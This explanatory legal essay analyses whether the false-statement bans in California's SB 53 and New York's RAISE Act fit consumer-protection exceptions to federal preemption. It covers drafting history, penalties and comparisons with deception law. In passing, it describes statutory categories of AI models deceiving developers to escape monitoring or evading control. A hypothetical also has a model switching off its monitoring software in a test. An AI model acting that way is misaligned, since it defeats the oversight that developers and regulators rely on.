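# Are the False-Statement Provisions of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act Consumer-Protection Law under Federal Preemption Exceptions?

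## What are SB 53, the RAISE Act and federal preemption?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws that regulate the companies building the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Both require the largest of these companies to publish a plan for keeping their models from contributing to a disaster, and both forbid materially false or misleading statements about that danger and about whether the company follows its plan. Federal preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Several proposals in Congress would preempt state AI laws to some degree, but such proposals usually exempt certain kinds of state law, including consumer-protection law. It is an open question whether the bans on false statements fall under one of these exemptions.

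### The two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable current models. The law firm Goodwin (2025) described the act as the country's first frontier AI safety legislation. SB 53 is the milder successor to SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024 and Newsom vetoed.

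Governor Kathy Hochul approved New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025. According to the law firm Davis Polk, her approval was conditional on the legislature passing agreed amendments that would bring the act closer to California's. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the 2025 text and put a new article into the state's General Business Law. Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, calls the result the final version. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so in early December 2026 only the California act is in force. Anything written about RAISE before the spring of 2026 may describe provisions that no longer exist.

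The new text follows SB 53 closely, often word for word, and both laws impose the same main duties. A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces the risk of catastrophe. Every covered developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, and a large developer must include summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Covered developers must also report critical safety incidents to a state office, within 15 days of discovery in California and within 72 hours in New York.

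AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the full act in an archive of AI legislation, lists ten topics that a framework must address. They include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could become dangerous, the safeguards that apply once a model crosses one, the use of outside evaluators, and the protection of model weights (the numerical parameters a thief would need to run the model). The codified New York law, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1421* (2026), has the same list but, unlike California's act, requires the developer to describe these topics "in detail." The term "critical safety incident" covers a few grave events, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher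 catastrophic risk.

Both legislatures expected that federal rules might arrive. Each act lets a state office designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting, and a developer that meets the federal standard then satisfies the state one. The option covers only incident reports, not false statements.

### Who and what they cover

The definitions in SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) are nearly identical. A foundation model has broad training data, general-purpose output and the ability to adapt to a wide range of tasks. It is a *frontier model* if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and other material modifications, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

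A *frontier developer* is a person, in practice a company, that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. The computing power a developer intends to use counts, so the duties can apply before the model is finished. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a small laboratory inside a very large corporation counts as large. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update these thresholds.

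*Catastrophic risk* has a much narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
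- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The laws still exclude some risks. A model's output does not count if the same information is publicly available in substantially similar form from another source, and neither does lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage. Most complaints about AI products, such as bad medical advice or biased hiring software, therefore fall outside both laws. A company that misdescribes those problems does not violate either one, though it may well violate some other law.

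A *frontier AI framework* consists of documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. The idea came from the industry. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published such frameworks, but not all of them reported consistently enough for the public to rely on their reports. The legislature added duties to have a framework and to comply with it.

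### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land," whatever state laws provide. Courts base the doctrine of preemption on that clause. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, divides preemption into two broad types. Preemption is express when the text of a federal statute or regulation displaces state law, and implied when the displacement follows from the federal law's structure and purpose.

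The Supreme Court's *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026) is a recent example of express preemption. The federal pesticide statute bars states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. John Durnell used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. A Missouri jury awarded him more than $1 million on the theory that the label should have carried a cancer warning. But the Environmental Protection Agency had approved the label without one, and federal rules required Monsanto to use the approved label. The Court held, 7 to 2, that Durnell's claim would add a labeling requirement and was therefore preempted. Missouri's duty to warn is ordinary tort law that applies to makers of all sorts of products, but the statute's labeling clause makes no exception for general law.

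Implied preemption most often arises from conflict, either because a company cannot obey both federal and state law or because the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve. The Supreme Court has interpreted impossibility broadly, finding it even where the company could have asked a federal agency for permission to follow the state rule, or could have stopped selling the product. Field preemption, another form of implied preemption, applies where federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves the states no room, as the Court has held of nuclear safety and the registration of aliens. It has little bearing on AI so far, since Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute.

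An exception, or savings clause, is the part of a preemptive statute that lists the state laws it does not preempt. Under the pesticide statute's exception, states may regulate the sale and use of a pesticide, although they may not add to its label. The Court noted in *Durnell* that a state could ban a pesticide outright. When a statute has both a preemption clause and an exception, a court must decide whether the preemption clause covers the state law and, if it does, whether the exception exempts it.

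A state law that survives a federal statute's preemption clause can still be preempted if it conflicts with federal law. The leading example is *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), in which a driver sued because her car had no airbag. The federal auto-safety statute had a preemption clause that did not cover such suits and a savings clause that preserved common-law liability. The Court nonetheless held that her claim conflicted with a federal standard that deliberately gave carmakers a choice among restraint systems. Similarly, an exception in a federal AI statute would protect a state law from that statute's preemption clause, but not necessarily from conflict preemption.

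Federal law can also preempt part of a state act and leave the rest in force. SB 53 gives way only to the extent that federal law preempts it, and both acts contain severability clauses, which preserve the rest of the act if a court strikes down one part. A federal statute could therefore preempt the duty to publish a framework but not the ban on false statements, or the reverse, so it makes sense to consider the false-statement provisions separately from the acts that contain them.

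### The presumption against preemption

In many doubtful cases, courts have applied a presumption against preemption. Under this rule, which the Supreme Court stated in 1947, a court does not read a federal statute as displacing the states' historic powers over health, safety and welfare unless that was Congress's "clear and manifest purpose." Protecting the public from deception is an old state function, so a state defending a ban on false statements would want to invoke the presumption. At its strongest, the presumption could decide a case. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), which concerned the same pesticide clause as *Durnell*, the Court wrote that if two readings of the clause were equally plausible, it would have a duty to choose the one that disfavored preemption.

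In 2016 the Court stopped applying the presumption against preemption in express preemption cases. *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust*, summarized by SCOTUSblog, concerned a Puerto Rican law that would have let the island's public utilities restructure their debts. The Court held 5–2 that the federal Bankruptcy Code preempted the law. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that, because the Code contains an express preemption clause, the Court would apply no presumption and would look to the clause's plain wording.

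Lawyers still argue over how much that decided. Adkins and colleagues write only that the Court "suggested" the rule, and they report a split in the federal appeals courts. Four circuits, including the Ninth, which covers California, have dropped the presumption in express-preemption cases. The Third has kept it for areas that states have historically regulated, reasoning that *Franklin* did not involve such an area. Reed Smith, whose lawyers write as defense counsel for manufacturers, considers the presumption abolished in express-preemption cases and notes that the *Durnell* majority never mentions it, even though *Bates* had relied on it.

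A court's silence about the presumption against preemption is weaker evidence than a holding. The Supreme Court left the presumption out of a 2008 decision on tobacco deliveries, then invoked it a year later in a case about drug labels. But both decisions came before *Franklin*, and *Durnell* came after. A state would be unwise to count on the presumption when a court interprets an express preemption clause in an AI statute, and probably also when it interprets the clause's exceptions. The state would have to rely on the statute's text. *Franklin* does not prevent a state from invoking the presumption in a conflict preemption case, where no express clause is at issue.

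### No federal statute yet

As of December 5, 2026, Congress has enacted no statute that overrides state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), dated November 29, lists the main attempts to override them in the past year as an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. The order, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It displaces no state law by itself, and the task force needs an existing federal law to sue under. The framework, released in March 2026, is a set of recommendations to Congress. In the proposed statement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) argues that a state law like Colorado's AI Act is impliedly preempted to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme.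 The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Colorado replaced its act before any court ruled on the suits challenging it.

The question about SB 53 and RAISE therefore depends on proposed texts, which keep changing. In June 2026, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would preempt state laws for three years. Under a summary that Trahan published on November 19, state laws would stand where they are more protective than the federal law.

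The false-statement provisions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act resemble consumer-protection law. Businesses in both states already have a general duty not to deceive the public, one of SB 53's findings mentions protecting consumers, and New York put RAISE in the same General Business Law that contains its main deception statute. But the provisions apply only to companies that train frontier models, and only to their statements about catastrophic risk or their own frameworks. A company that has never trained such a model could publish the same falsehood about the same danger without violating either provision. The provisions might therefore fall under a preemption exception for consumer-protection laws but not under one for generally applicable laws.

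## What do the two laws forbid developers to say?

California's ban on false statements is section 22757.12(e) of the Business and Professions Code, enacted by SB 53 (text in AGORA). Its *risk clause* applies to every frontier developer and bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk that the developer's own models pose, or about how the developer manages that risk. Its *framework clause* forbids a large frontier developer to make such a statement about its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework. Neither clause applies to a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. New York copied the provision almost word for word into section 1421(4) of its General Business Law.

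### What makes a statement unlawful

The risk clause covers only statements about the company's own models, so it does not ban falsehoods about a competitor's model. It bans false statements that exaggerate risk as well as those that understate it. A developer that invented an alarming test result, perhaps to attract attention, would breach the clause just as one that hid a result would.

Neither act defines "materially." Lawyers generally use the word for facts important enough to affect a reasonable person's judgment, and a court would probably start with that meaning. The word "misleading" extends the ban to statements that are literally true but leave a false impression. Silence alone is not a statement, and both acts allow some omissions even in the documents they require. A developer may redact its framework or transparency report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety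 or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years, which would help an attorney general investigate a suspected falsehood.

Under the text of the two laws, the state need not show that anyone believed the statement, bought anything because of it or lost money. It also does not matter where or to whom the developer makes the statement, so a blog post or a letter to a regulator counts as much as an advertisement. These missing requirements complicate the comparison with ordinary deception statutes.

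The state also does not have to prove that the developer knew the statement was false. The developer's state of mind matters only under the exemption, which requires a statement to be both made in good faith and reasonable. A developer that sincerely believed a false statement still breaks the law if the belief was unreasonable, for instance because nobody checked the test logs. This is close to a negligence standard. Neither act specifies which side has to prove good faith, or whose good faith counts when the employee who made the statement did not know what a colleague on the testing team knew.

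### Three false statements

Northmere, a hypothetical company, has trained a frontier model, sells access to it in California and New York, and had $2 billion in revenue last year, so it is a large frontier developer under both acts. It makes three false statements without reasonable grounds for believing any of them.

In the *marketing claim*, Northmere tells business customers on its website that it completed every test its framework requires before releasing the model, when in fact it skipped two. The claim breaches the framework clause, and skipping the tests is a separate violation because both acts also require a large developer to comply with its framework. The claim probably breaches the risk clause too, since a framework exists to manage catastrophic risk and a lie about following it is usually a lie about managing that risk. A court might resist that reading because it would make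 the framework clause almost redundant.

The *understated test result* is in the transparency report that Northmere published with the model. Northmere's testers found that the model gave expert-level help on 14 of 20 tasks related to biological weapons, but the report gives the number as 4. This breaches the risk clause. Northmere has probably also failed to publish a compliant document, because a large developer's report must summarize the results of its risk assessments.

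Northmere's lawyers could point out that the definition of catastrophic risk covers only *foreseeable and material* risks. If even the true result did not meet that definition, they could argue, the report was not about catastrophic risk. The attorney general would answer that a developer reporting a low risk is still making a statement about the risk. That is the more natural reading, since the reports exist to summarize assessments of catastrophic risk, including those that find little of it. SB 53 also directs courts to construe it liberally.

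In the *testimony*, Northmere's policy director tells a state legislative committee that no model the company uses internally can evade its controls, although two months earlier one of them had switched off its monitoring software in a test. The statement breaches the risk clause for either of two reasons. Evading a developer's control is a listed kind of catastrophic incident, and the definition covers a developer's own use of a model as well as its release. The controls are also part of how Northmere manages the risk, so the statement is about its management whether or not an escape would have killed anyone. The framework clause applies only if the director mentions the framework. No customer heard the testimony and nobody bought anything because of it, so it is the hardest of the three to describe as consumer deception.

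### Who faces a penalty

Section 22757.15 of the California code sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The penalty applies only to a large frontier developer that makes a forbidden statement, fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or fails to comply with its own framework. The risk clause also forbids smaller frontier developers to lie about catastrophic risk, but SB 53 itself sets no penalty for them if they do.

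If Northmere had only $400 million in revenue, its testimony would still be unlawful, but the attorney general could not collect a penalty for it under this section. The prohibition would still have one effect under the act, because an employee responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents may report a violation to the attorney general or a federal authority, and no frontier developer, whatever its size, may retaliate. Other state laws might impose a penalty, because SB 53's duties add to those under existing law.

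New York's act has the same gap. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) correctly lists the ban on false statements among the provisions that all frontier developers must obey, but the penalty section, 1427, covers only large developers. The amended article also has no whistleblower section, so the article itself does not penalize a smaller developer's false statement.

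A large developer's potential penalty depends on how a court counts violations, and neither act contains a rule for counting them. If Northmere repeated its marketing claim on fifty web pages, the attorney general might allege one violation or fifty. In California, the maximum penalty would be $1 million for one violation or $50 million for fifty.

### How California arrived at its wording

According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, an early version of SB 53 addressed false statements by barring retaliation against employees who disclosed that a developer had made false or misleading statements about its management of risk. By July 2025 the bill contained a direct ban. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, describes a ban that applied only to large developers, covered statements about catastrophic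 risk and its management, and had no exemption. The committee's amendments extended the ban to statements about a developer's compliance with its safety protocol, as the bill then called the framework.

The bill had left the amount of the penalty blank, and the committee's amendments filled it in with three tiers:

- up to $10,000 for an unknowing violation that endangered nobody, with 30 days to put a first one right;
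- up to $100,000 for a violation that was either knowing or dangerous, but not both;
- up to $1 million for a knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, and up to $10 million for any repeat.

Whether a developer knew a statement was false thus affected the penalty but not whether the statement was legal. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups objected and asked that the ban reach only statements made "intentionally," or at least "intentionally or recklessly." Either wording would have allowed falsehoods that were merely careless.

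The September amendments gave the industry part of what it wanted. The committee's second *SB 53* (2025) analysis, prepared for the September 11 hearing, lists the good-faith exemption and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million among the changes meant to address the opposition's concerns. At the hearing, Adam Billen of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, attributed the final round of amendments to negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). The committee passed the bill 12 to 1.

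The exemption protects developers less than an intent standard would, because a statement must be reasonable as well as honest. The penalty cut also helped only some violators. The $10 million penalty had applied only to repeated, knowing and dangerous violations. When the penalty tiers were removed, the maximum for an unknowing and harmless violation rose from $10,000 to $1 million, and developers lost the right to correct a first mistake. The trade groups complained that the new version threatened a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to cure violations. A court would presumably set a small penalty for a small error, since the amount depends on severity, but the act no longer guarantees it.

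The enforcement gap also dates from September. In July the bill covered only "large developers," and all of them owed the duties and faced the penalties. The September text raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, extended the risk clause to every frontier developer, and limited the penalties to large ones. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told the committee that he did not want to place the same obligations on startups as on "a Google or a Meta or an OpenAI." Exempting startups from the penalties fits that aim, but it makes the ban on their false statements largely symbolic.

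### New York's two versions

The RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 had a different ban. According to *Guide to the RAISE Act*, it prohibited large developers from *knowingly* making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in, or regarding, documents about safety protocols and the disclosure of safety incidents. The original penalties for breaching RAISE's transparency requirements were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat, according to the committee's September analysis of SB 53.

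That ban would have covered less of what Northmere said. It probably would not have covered the testimony, which mentions no safety document. The understated test result is in a transparency report, which the original act did not require, so the state would have had to argue that the report was "regarding" the safety protocol. The marketing claim fits the ban best, because it is about whether the company followed its protocol. In each case the state would also have had to prove that Northmere knew the truth.

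The text that replaced it is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the official print of S. 8828. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) shows that the provision is now part of Article 44-B of the General Business Law, sections 1420 to 1429. It contains California's two clauses and exemption. The attorney general may seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and section 1427 rules out private lawsuits under the article. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

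| Version | Whom it binds | What it covers | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025, with committee amendments | Large developers | Catastrophic risk, its management, compliance with the safety protocol | Irrelevant to liability; knowledge raises the penalty | $10 million for a repeated, knowing and dangerous violation |
| SB 53 as enacted | All frontier developers on risk; large ones on the framework | The same subjects, in any setting | Exempt if in good faith and reasonable | $1 million; large developers only |
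| RAISE, original | Large developers | Statements and omissions in or regarding safety documents | Knowing | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE as amended | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million; large developers only |

New York cut its fines by 90 percent but widened the ban to cover careless statements and statements made anywhere. The wider ban matters for preemption. The original ban mostly protected the accuracy of documents that the act itself required, so it would have had little left to cover if a federal statute had displaced the duty to produce them. The amended risk clause applies even when there is no document. The framework clause doesn't depend on the duty to publish either, since developers were writing frameworks voluntarily before either act existed. A state that lost the power to require frameworks could still prosecute lies about them,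 provided that the ban itself survived.

New York has a separate rule against false information. Section 1428 requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, giving its identity, addresses, owners and contact people. The office can charge the developer $1,000 for each day that false information in the statement goes uncorrected, and the good-faith exemption does not apply. The rule concerns who the company is rather than what its models might do, and it looks much more like business registration than deception law.

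### Is silence safer than candor?

One objection to the ban is that it will lead cautious companies to say less about catastrophic risk. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that any statement might turn out to be "materially false or misleading," while a company that gives no interviews and publishes no posts on the subject avoids that danger. The commenter argued that the effect would be worst for views that contradict prevailing opinion, and compared it to the COVID-19 pandemic.

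The first reply relied on the good-faith exemption and on a guess that the state would find it hard to prove bad faith in court. But the act does not settle whether the state has the burden of proof. The exemption also requires that the statement be reasonable, and a judge could find a sincere but unpopular forecast unreasonable because most experts disagreed with it. This is the most serious form of the worry, though a forecast about an uncertain future may not be a "false" statement.

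Another reply was that the act does not allow complete silence, since developers must publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. The objector answered that companies can still choose to say nothing in podcasts and blog posts. Both are right, but the reply holds only for large developers. A smaller developer's transparency report has to contain seven basic items, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and none of them concerns catastrophic risk. Smaller developers can therefore stay silent about that risk, but they also face no penalty for speaking about it. The objection therefore matters only for the voluntary speech of large developers, which do face penalties. SB 53 encourages them to disclose more than it requires, and every extra disclosure is subject to the ban. New York's amended text leaves out that encouragement.

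Even there, the pressure to say less is probably modest. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, although the publicity of a lawsuit could cost more. In Northmere's case, the policy director could have told the committee that one model had evaded monitoring in a test and that the company had since fixed the fault. If true, that statement would have been as safe legally as saying nothing. Confident assurances that nobody has checked do become riskier, but discouraging those is much of the ban's purpose. Another participant in the discussion observed that companies already have reasons to avoid the subject, and the reply was that they can always have more. Neither side offered evidence of how company lawyers behave.

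A knowledge requirement, like the one in the original RAISE Act, would have removed most of the objection, since an honest speaker would not have been liable for an unreasonable mistake. It would also have made the ban harder to enforce, because the state would have had to prove what people inside the company knew, and a developer could have protected itself by keeping its test results from its spokespeople.

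## How closely do these prohibitions resemble ordinary deception law?

Cheated customers have long been able to sue for fraud under the common law, the rules that judges developed case by case. In the twentieth century, legislatures added statutes against deceptive business practices, which are easier to enforce than common-law fraud. If Congress exempts consumer-protection laws from preemption, California and New York will argue that their bans on false statements belong with these statutes. The bans closely resemble the statutes in some respects but not in others, and the resemblance depends a good deal on which false statement a developer makes.

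### Fraud and the statutes that relaxed it

Common-law fraud is the hardest of these claims to prove. The plaintiff must generally show that the defendant made a false statement of material fact, knew it was false or was reckless about its truth, and intended the plaintiff to act on it. The plaintiff must also have justifiably relied on the statement and been harmed as a result. California's Civil Code goes a little further by defining deceit to include false assertions made without reasonable grounds for believing them.

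Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce," and only the FTC can enforce it. Under the FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a letter to a House committee chairman from which two commissioners dissented, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choice or conduct regarding a product. The FTC need not show that anyone was actually misled. It also does not prove injury separately, since consumers who would have chosen differently but for the deception have already been injured. It presumes that express claims are material, and it also treats claims as material if they significantly involve health or safety. It generally does not pursue correctly stated opinions or boasts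 that nobody takes seriously.

California has two main statutes against deceptive business practices, which the state's Supreme Court summarized in *Kasky v. Nike, Inc.* (2002). The Unfair Competition Law (UCL) forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice." The False Advertising Law forbids statements made to sell goods or services that the seller knows, or with reasonable care should know, are untrue or misleading. Under both, a plaintiff need only show that members of the public are likely to be deceived. Anyone could then sue on the public's behalf, but Proposition 64, which voters approved in 2004, limits private suits to people who have lost money or property.

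The word "unlawful" in the UCL lets a plaintiff treat a business's violation of another law as unfair competition, so a breach of SB 53's ban on false statements may also breach the UCL. That might create a penalty for smaller frontier developers, for whom SB 53 itself sets none. But such a claim would depend on SB 53's rule, and would presumably fail if federal law had preempted that rule.

New York's General Business Law forbids deceptive business practices in section 349 and false advertising in section 350. The state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, held in *Gaidon v Guardian Life Ins Co of Am* (2001) that section 349 covers more than common-law fraud. The leading decision on the section's elements is the same court's *Pension Fund v. Marine Bank* (1995), which lawyers call *Oswego Laborers*. Two union benefit funds had opened savings accounts at a bank, which gave them the signature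 card meant for profit-making companies and then paid no interest on balances above a cap, so the funds lost about $30,000. The court required them to show that the bank's conduct was consumer-oriented, that it was misleading in a material way, and that it injured them, but not that the bank intended to deceive them or that they justifiably relied on its conduct.

Conduct is consumer-oriented if it has a broader impact on consumers at large. Although the funds were organizations, they met that test because the bank had treated them like any other customer opening an account. A private contract dispute would not meet the test.

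For a few months, New York dropped this requirement for suits by the attorney general. An act that Governor Hochul approved in December 2025 let the attorney general sue whether or not a practice was consumer-oriented, but an amendment repealed that provision. The law firm Hinshaw, in *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment to the New York FAIR Business Practices* (2026), reads the repeal as preserving the older case law. Copies of section 349 from early 2026, such as Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349*, still contain the repealed provision.

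### Element by element

| | Common-law fraud | FTC Act, section 5 | California UCL and False Advertising Law | New York sections 349 and 350 | False-statement provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speaker** | Anyone | Businesses in or affecting commerce | Any business; for advertising, any seller | Any business or service provider | Frontier developers on risk; large ones on their frameworks |
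| **Audience** | The person the speaker meant to deceive | Consumers | Members of the public, as likely buyers | Consumers at large | Anyone |
| **Materiality** | Required | Likely to affect a consumer's choice | Part of whether the public is likely to be deceived | Misleading in a material way to a reasonable consumer | Required, but not defined |
| **State of mind** | Knowing or reckless | Irrelevant | UCL: irrelevant; advertising: knew or should have known | Irrelevant to liability | Exempt if in good faith and reasonable |
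| **Reliance** | Justifiable reliance | Not required | Not required in public suits | Not required | Not required |
| **Injury** | Actual loss | Inferred from materiality | Loss of money or property, private suits only | Actual harm, private suits only | Not required |
| **Who may sue** | The victim | The FTC | Public prosecutors; people who lost money or property | Attorney general; injured people | Attorney general, for penalties against large developers |

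Like every modern deception statute, the false-statement provisions require much less than fraud does. They omit the elements of reliance and injury, but this matters little because the FTC and state attorneys general don't have to prove those elements either. The state-of-mind requirements are also similar. The AI acts make a careless developer liable, just as California's False Advertising Law makes a careless advertiser liable. The AI provisions are more lenient than the UCL, under which a business can be liable for a misleading statement even if it took reasonable care.

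The AI provisions differ from ordinary deception law in two important ways. They apply only to frontier developers rather than to all sellers, and they do not specify whom they protect, whereas ordinary deception law protects people as buyers.

The AI acts also differ from deception law on materiality. In deception law, a fact is material to someone's decision about a product. Neither AI act specifies whose decision counts or what that decision must concern. If a court borrowed the FTC's definition, the provisions would cover only falsehoods that might sway a customer, and they would closely resemble consumer protection law. A falsehood that might sway a legislator or an emergency planner would fall outside that definition but could still be material in the everyday sense. The broader reading seems more likely because the provisions are not limited to statements made in selling something.

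Ordinary deception law is wider than the AI provisions in one way, because it covers misleading omissions and they cover only statements. The New York court in *Oswego* was particularly concerned about a business that alone holds material information and keeps it from customers.

Section 349 also contains a defense that the RAISE Act's ban on developers' false statements lacks. According to Public.Law, a business has a complete defense if its practice is subject to, and complies with, the rules of a federal agency. New York's general deception law therefore yields to federal regulation to some extent.

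### Nike's factories

The argument for resemblance starts with the central wrong in both bodies of law, a business telling its audience something false and important about its own affairs. California and New York both put their bans in codes that regulate business. Their legislative findings mention protecting consumers and advancing competition, which are also aims of the UCL.

The strongest support comes from *Kasky v. Nike, Inc*. Starting in 1996, press reports alleged that workers in the Asian factories making Nike's products were underpaid, abused and exposed to toxic chemicals. Nike responded with press releases and letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors, saying that the workers were protected from abuse and earned on average double the local minimum wage. Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued under the UCL and the False Advertising Law, alleging that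 these statements were false and that Nike had made them to protect its sales.

Nike argued that the First Amendment protected its side of a public debate. That defense depended on whether its statements were commercial speech, since a state may prohibit false commercial speech entirely. The court held, four to three, that they were. It considered the speaker, the intended audience and the content of the message. Nike was a seller, its letters and press releases were aimed at actual and potential buyers, and the statements were factual claims about its own operations, which it was in a good position to verify. The court left Nike's opinions on policy, such as the merits of globalization, fully protected. It assumed Kasky's allegations were true and did not decide whether Nike had lied.

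The decision matters for AI because the people at risk in Nike's factories were not its customers. Nike's treatment of its workers did not make the shoes any worse, but the court reasoned that many shoppers care about how a company treats its workers when they decide what to buy. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would likewise be bystanders. A company that chooses a model partly because its developer seems careful about biological weapons is much like a shopper who wants shoes made by well-treated workers. On this reasoning, a false statement about a danger to other people can still deceive a consumer.

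Justice Ming Chin objected in dissent that the ruling handicapped one side of a debate by holding Nike strictly liable for honest mistakes that its critics could make without liability. That objection has less force against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which excuse reasonable mistakes made in good faith, but they too bind developers and not their critics. The Cato Institute's *Nike v. Kasky and the Definition of Commercial Speech* recounts that the US Supreme Court agreed to review the case, then dismissed it in 2003 without a ruling. The California ruling therefore still stands in that state, but it does not bind New York's courts.

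A deception statute can cover one narrow subject. The *Kasky* court listed several such California statutes, including bans on falsely labeling a product as made in the United States or by blind workers. But those bans apply to any seller who makes such a claim, so they are better precedent for a law limited to one kind of false claim than for one limited to one kind of company.

### Safety rules or consumer rules?

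The purpose of the two acts weighs against all this. One of the sixteen findings in SB 53 (text in AGORA) mentions consumers, in a list that also includes using industry expertise and recognizing leading safety practices. Much of the rest concerns catastrophic risk, public safety and the government's need for timely information. New York's ten findings, in the New York State Senate's print of the bill, also mention consumers once. Neither act's findings discuss false statements, so they are weak evidence about the ban itself, in either direction.

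The placement of these statutes in the state codes does not help the states much either. California's UCL is in the Business and Professions Code's division for general business regulations, and SB 53 is in the next division, for special business regulations. New York put section 349 in an article whose title begins "Consumer Protection" and the RAISE Act in a separate article.

State officials have sometimes made the same distinction. In a letter opposing preemption (California Attorney General, 2025), Rob Bonta described the new frontier-model requirements as a guard against catastrophic harm and separately noted that AI companies, like anyone else doing business in the state, must obey its existing consumer-protection laws. A developer's lawyer would quote that letter, but Bonta was describing the whole act and had no reason to classify one subdivision of it.

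New York's amendments give a developer a stronger argument. Hochul signed the bill restoring the case law on consumer-oriented conduct on March 27, 2026, the same day as the RAISE amendments. The New York Insurance Association's *Bills on the Move* (2026) lists the two bills as chapters 94 and 96 of that year's laws. New York thus kept a consumer requirement in its general deception statute, section 349, while enacting a ban on developers' false statements that has none. It is hard to read the RAISE ban as a mere application of section 349 when the state had just declined to extend that section so far. New York can reply that it enacted the ban because ordinary law left a gap, and that a law filling a gap in consumer protection may still protect consumers.

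### What if the framework were voluntary?

A subtler objection to the framework clause is that a false claim of compliance matters largely because the state requires a framework. If so, the clause helps enforce a safety regulation, as a ban on falsifying inspection records does, and has little to do with deceiving customers.

Suppose that neither state had passed its act, and that Northmere, the hypothetical developer, had voluntarily published a safety framework. If it then told customers that it had run every test in the framework when it had skipped two, the claim would still be deceptive. The FTC's policy presumes that express claims like this one are material, and the claim also concerns safety. Nike's case was similar, because Nike had voluntarily accepted responsibility for its subcontractors' compliance with local labor law, and the suit was about what it then said to the public.

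The test is realistic because the major developers were publishing frameworks before either act existed. It shows that the wrong that the framework clause prohibits does not depend on the mandate, at least when customers are the audience.

SB 53's framework mandate makes false statements easier to prove. A company can promise "rigorous testing" in a voluntary framework, and its later claim to have kept that promise may be too vague to be false. A framework that covers SB 53's required topics gives a court something more definite to compare the claim with. A customer may also infer more from "we comply with our framework" when the law prescribes what the framework must address.

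The test gives the opposite result for statements that no customer sees. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and those summaries are exempt from public-records requests. If Northmere lied in one, it would deceive only the state. The lie would matter because the state requires the summaries and acts on them, and the most similar laws are those against false statements to government officials. The risk clause uses the same words to cover this lie and a lie in an advertisement.

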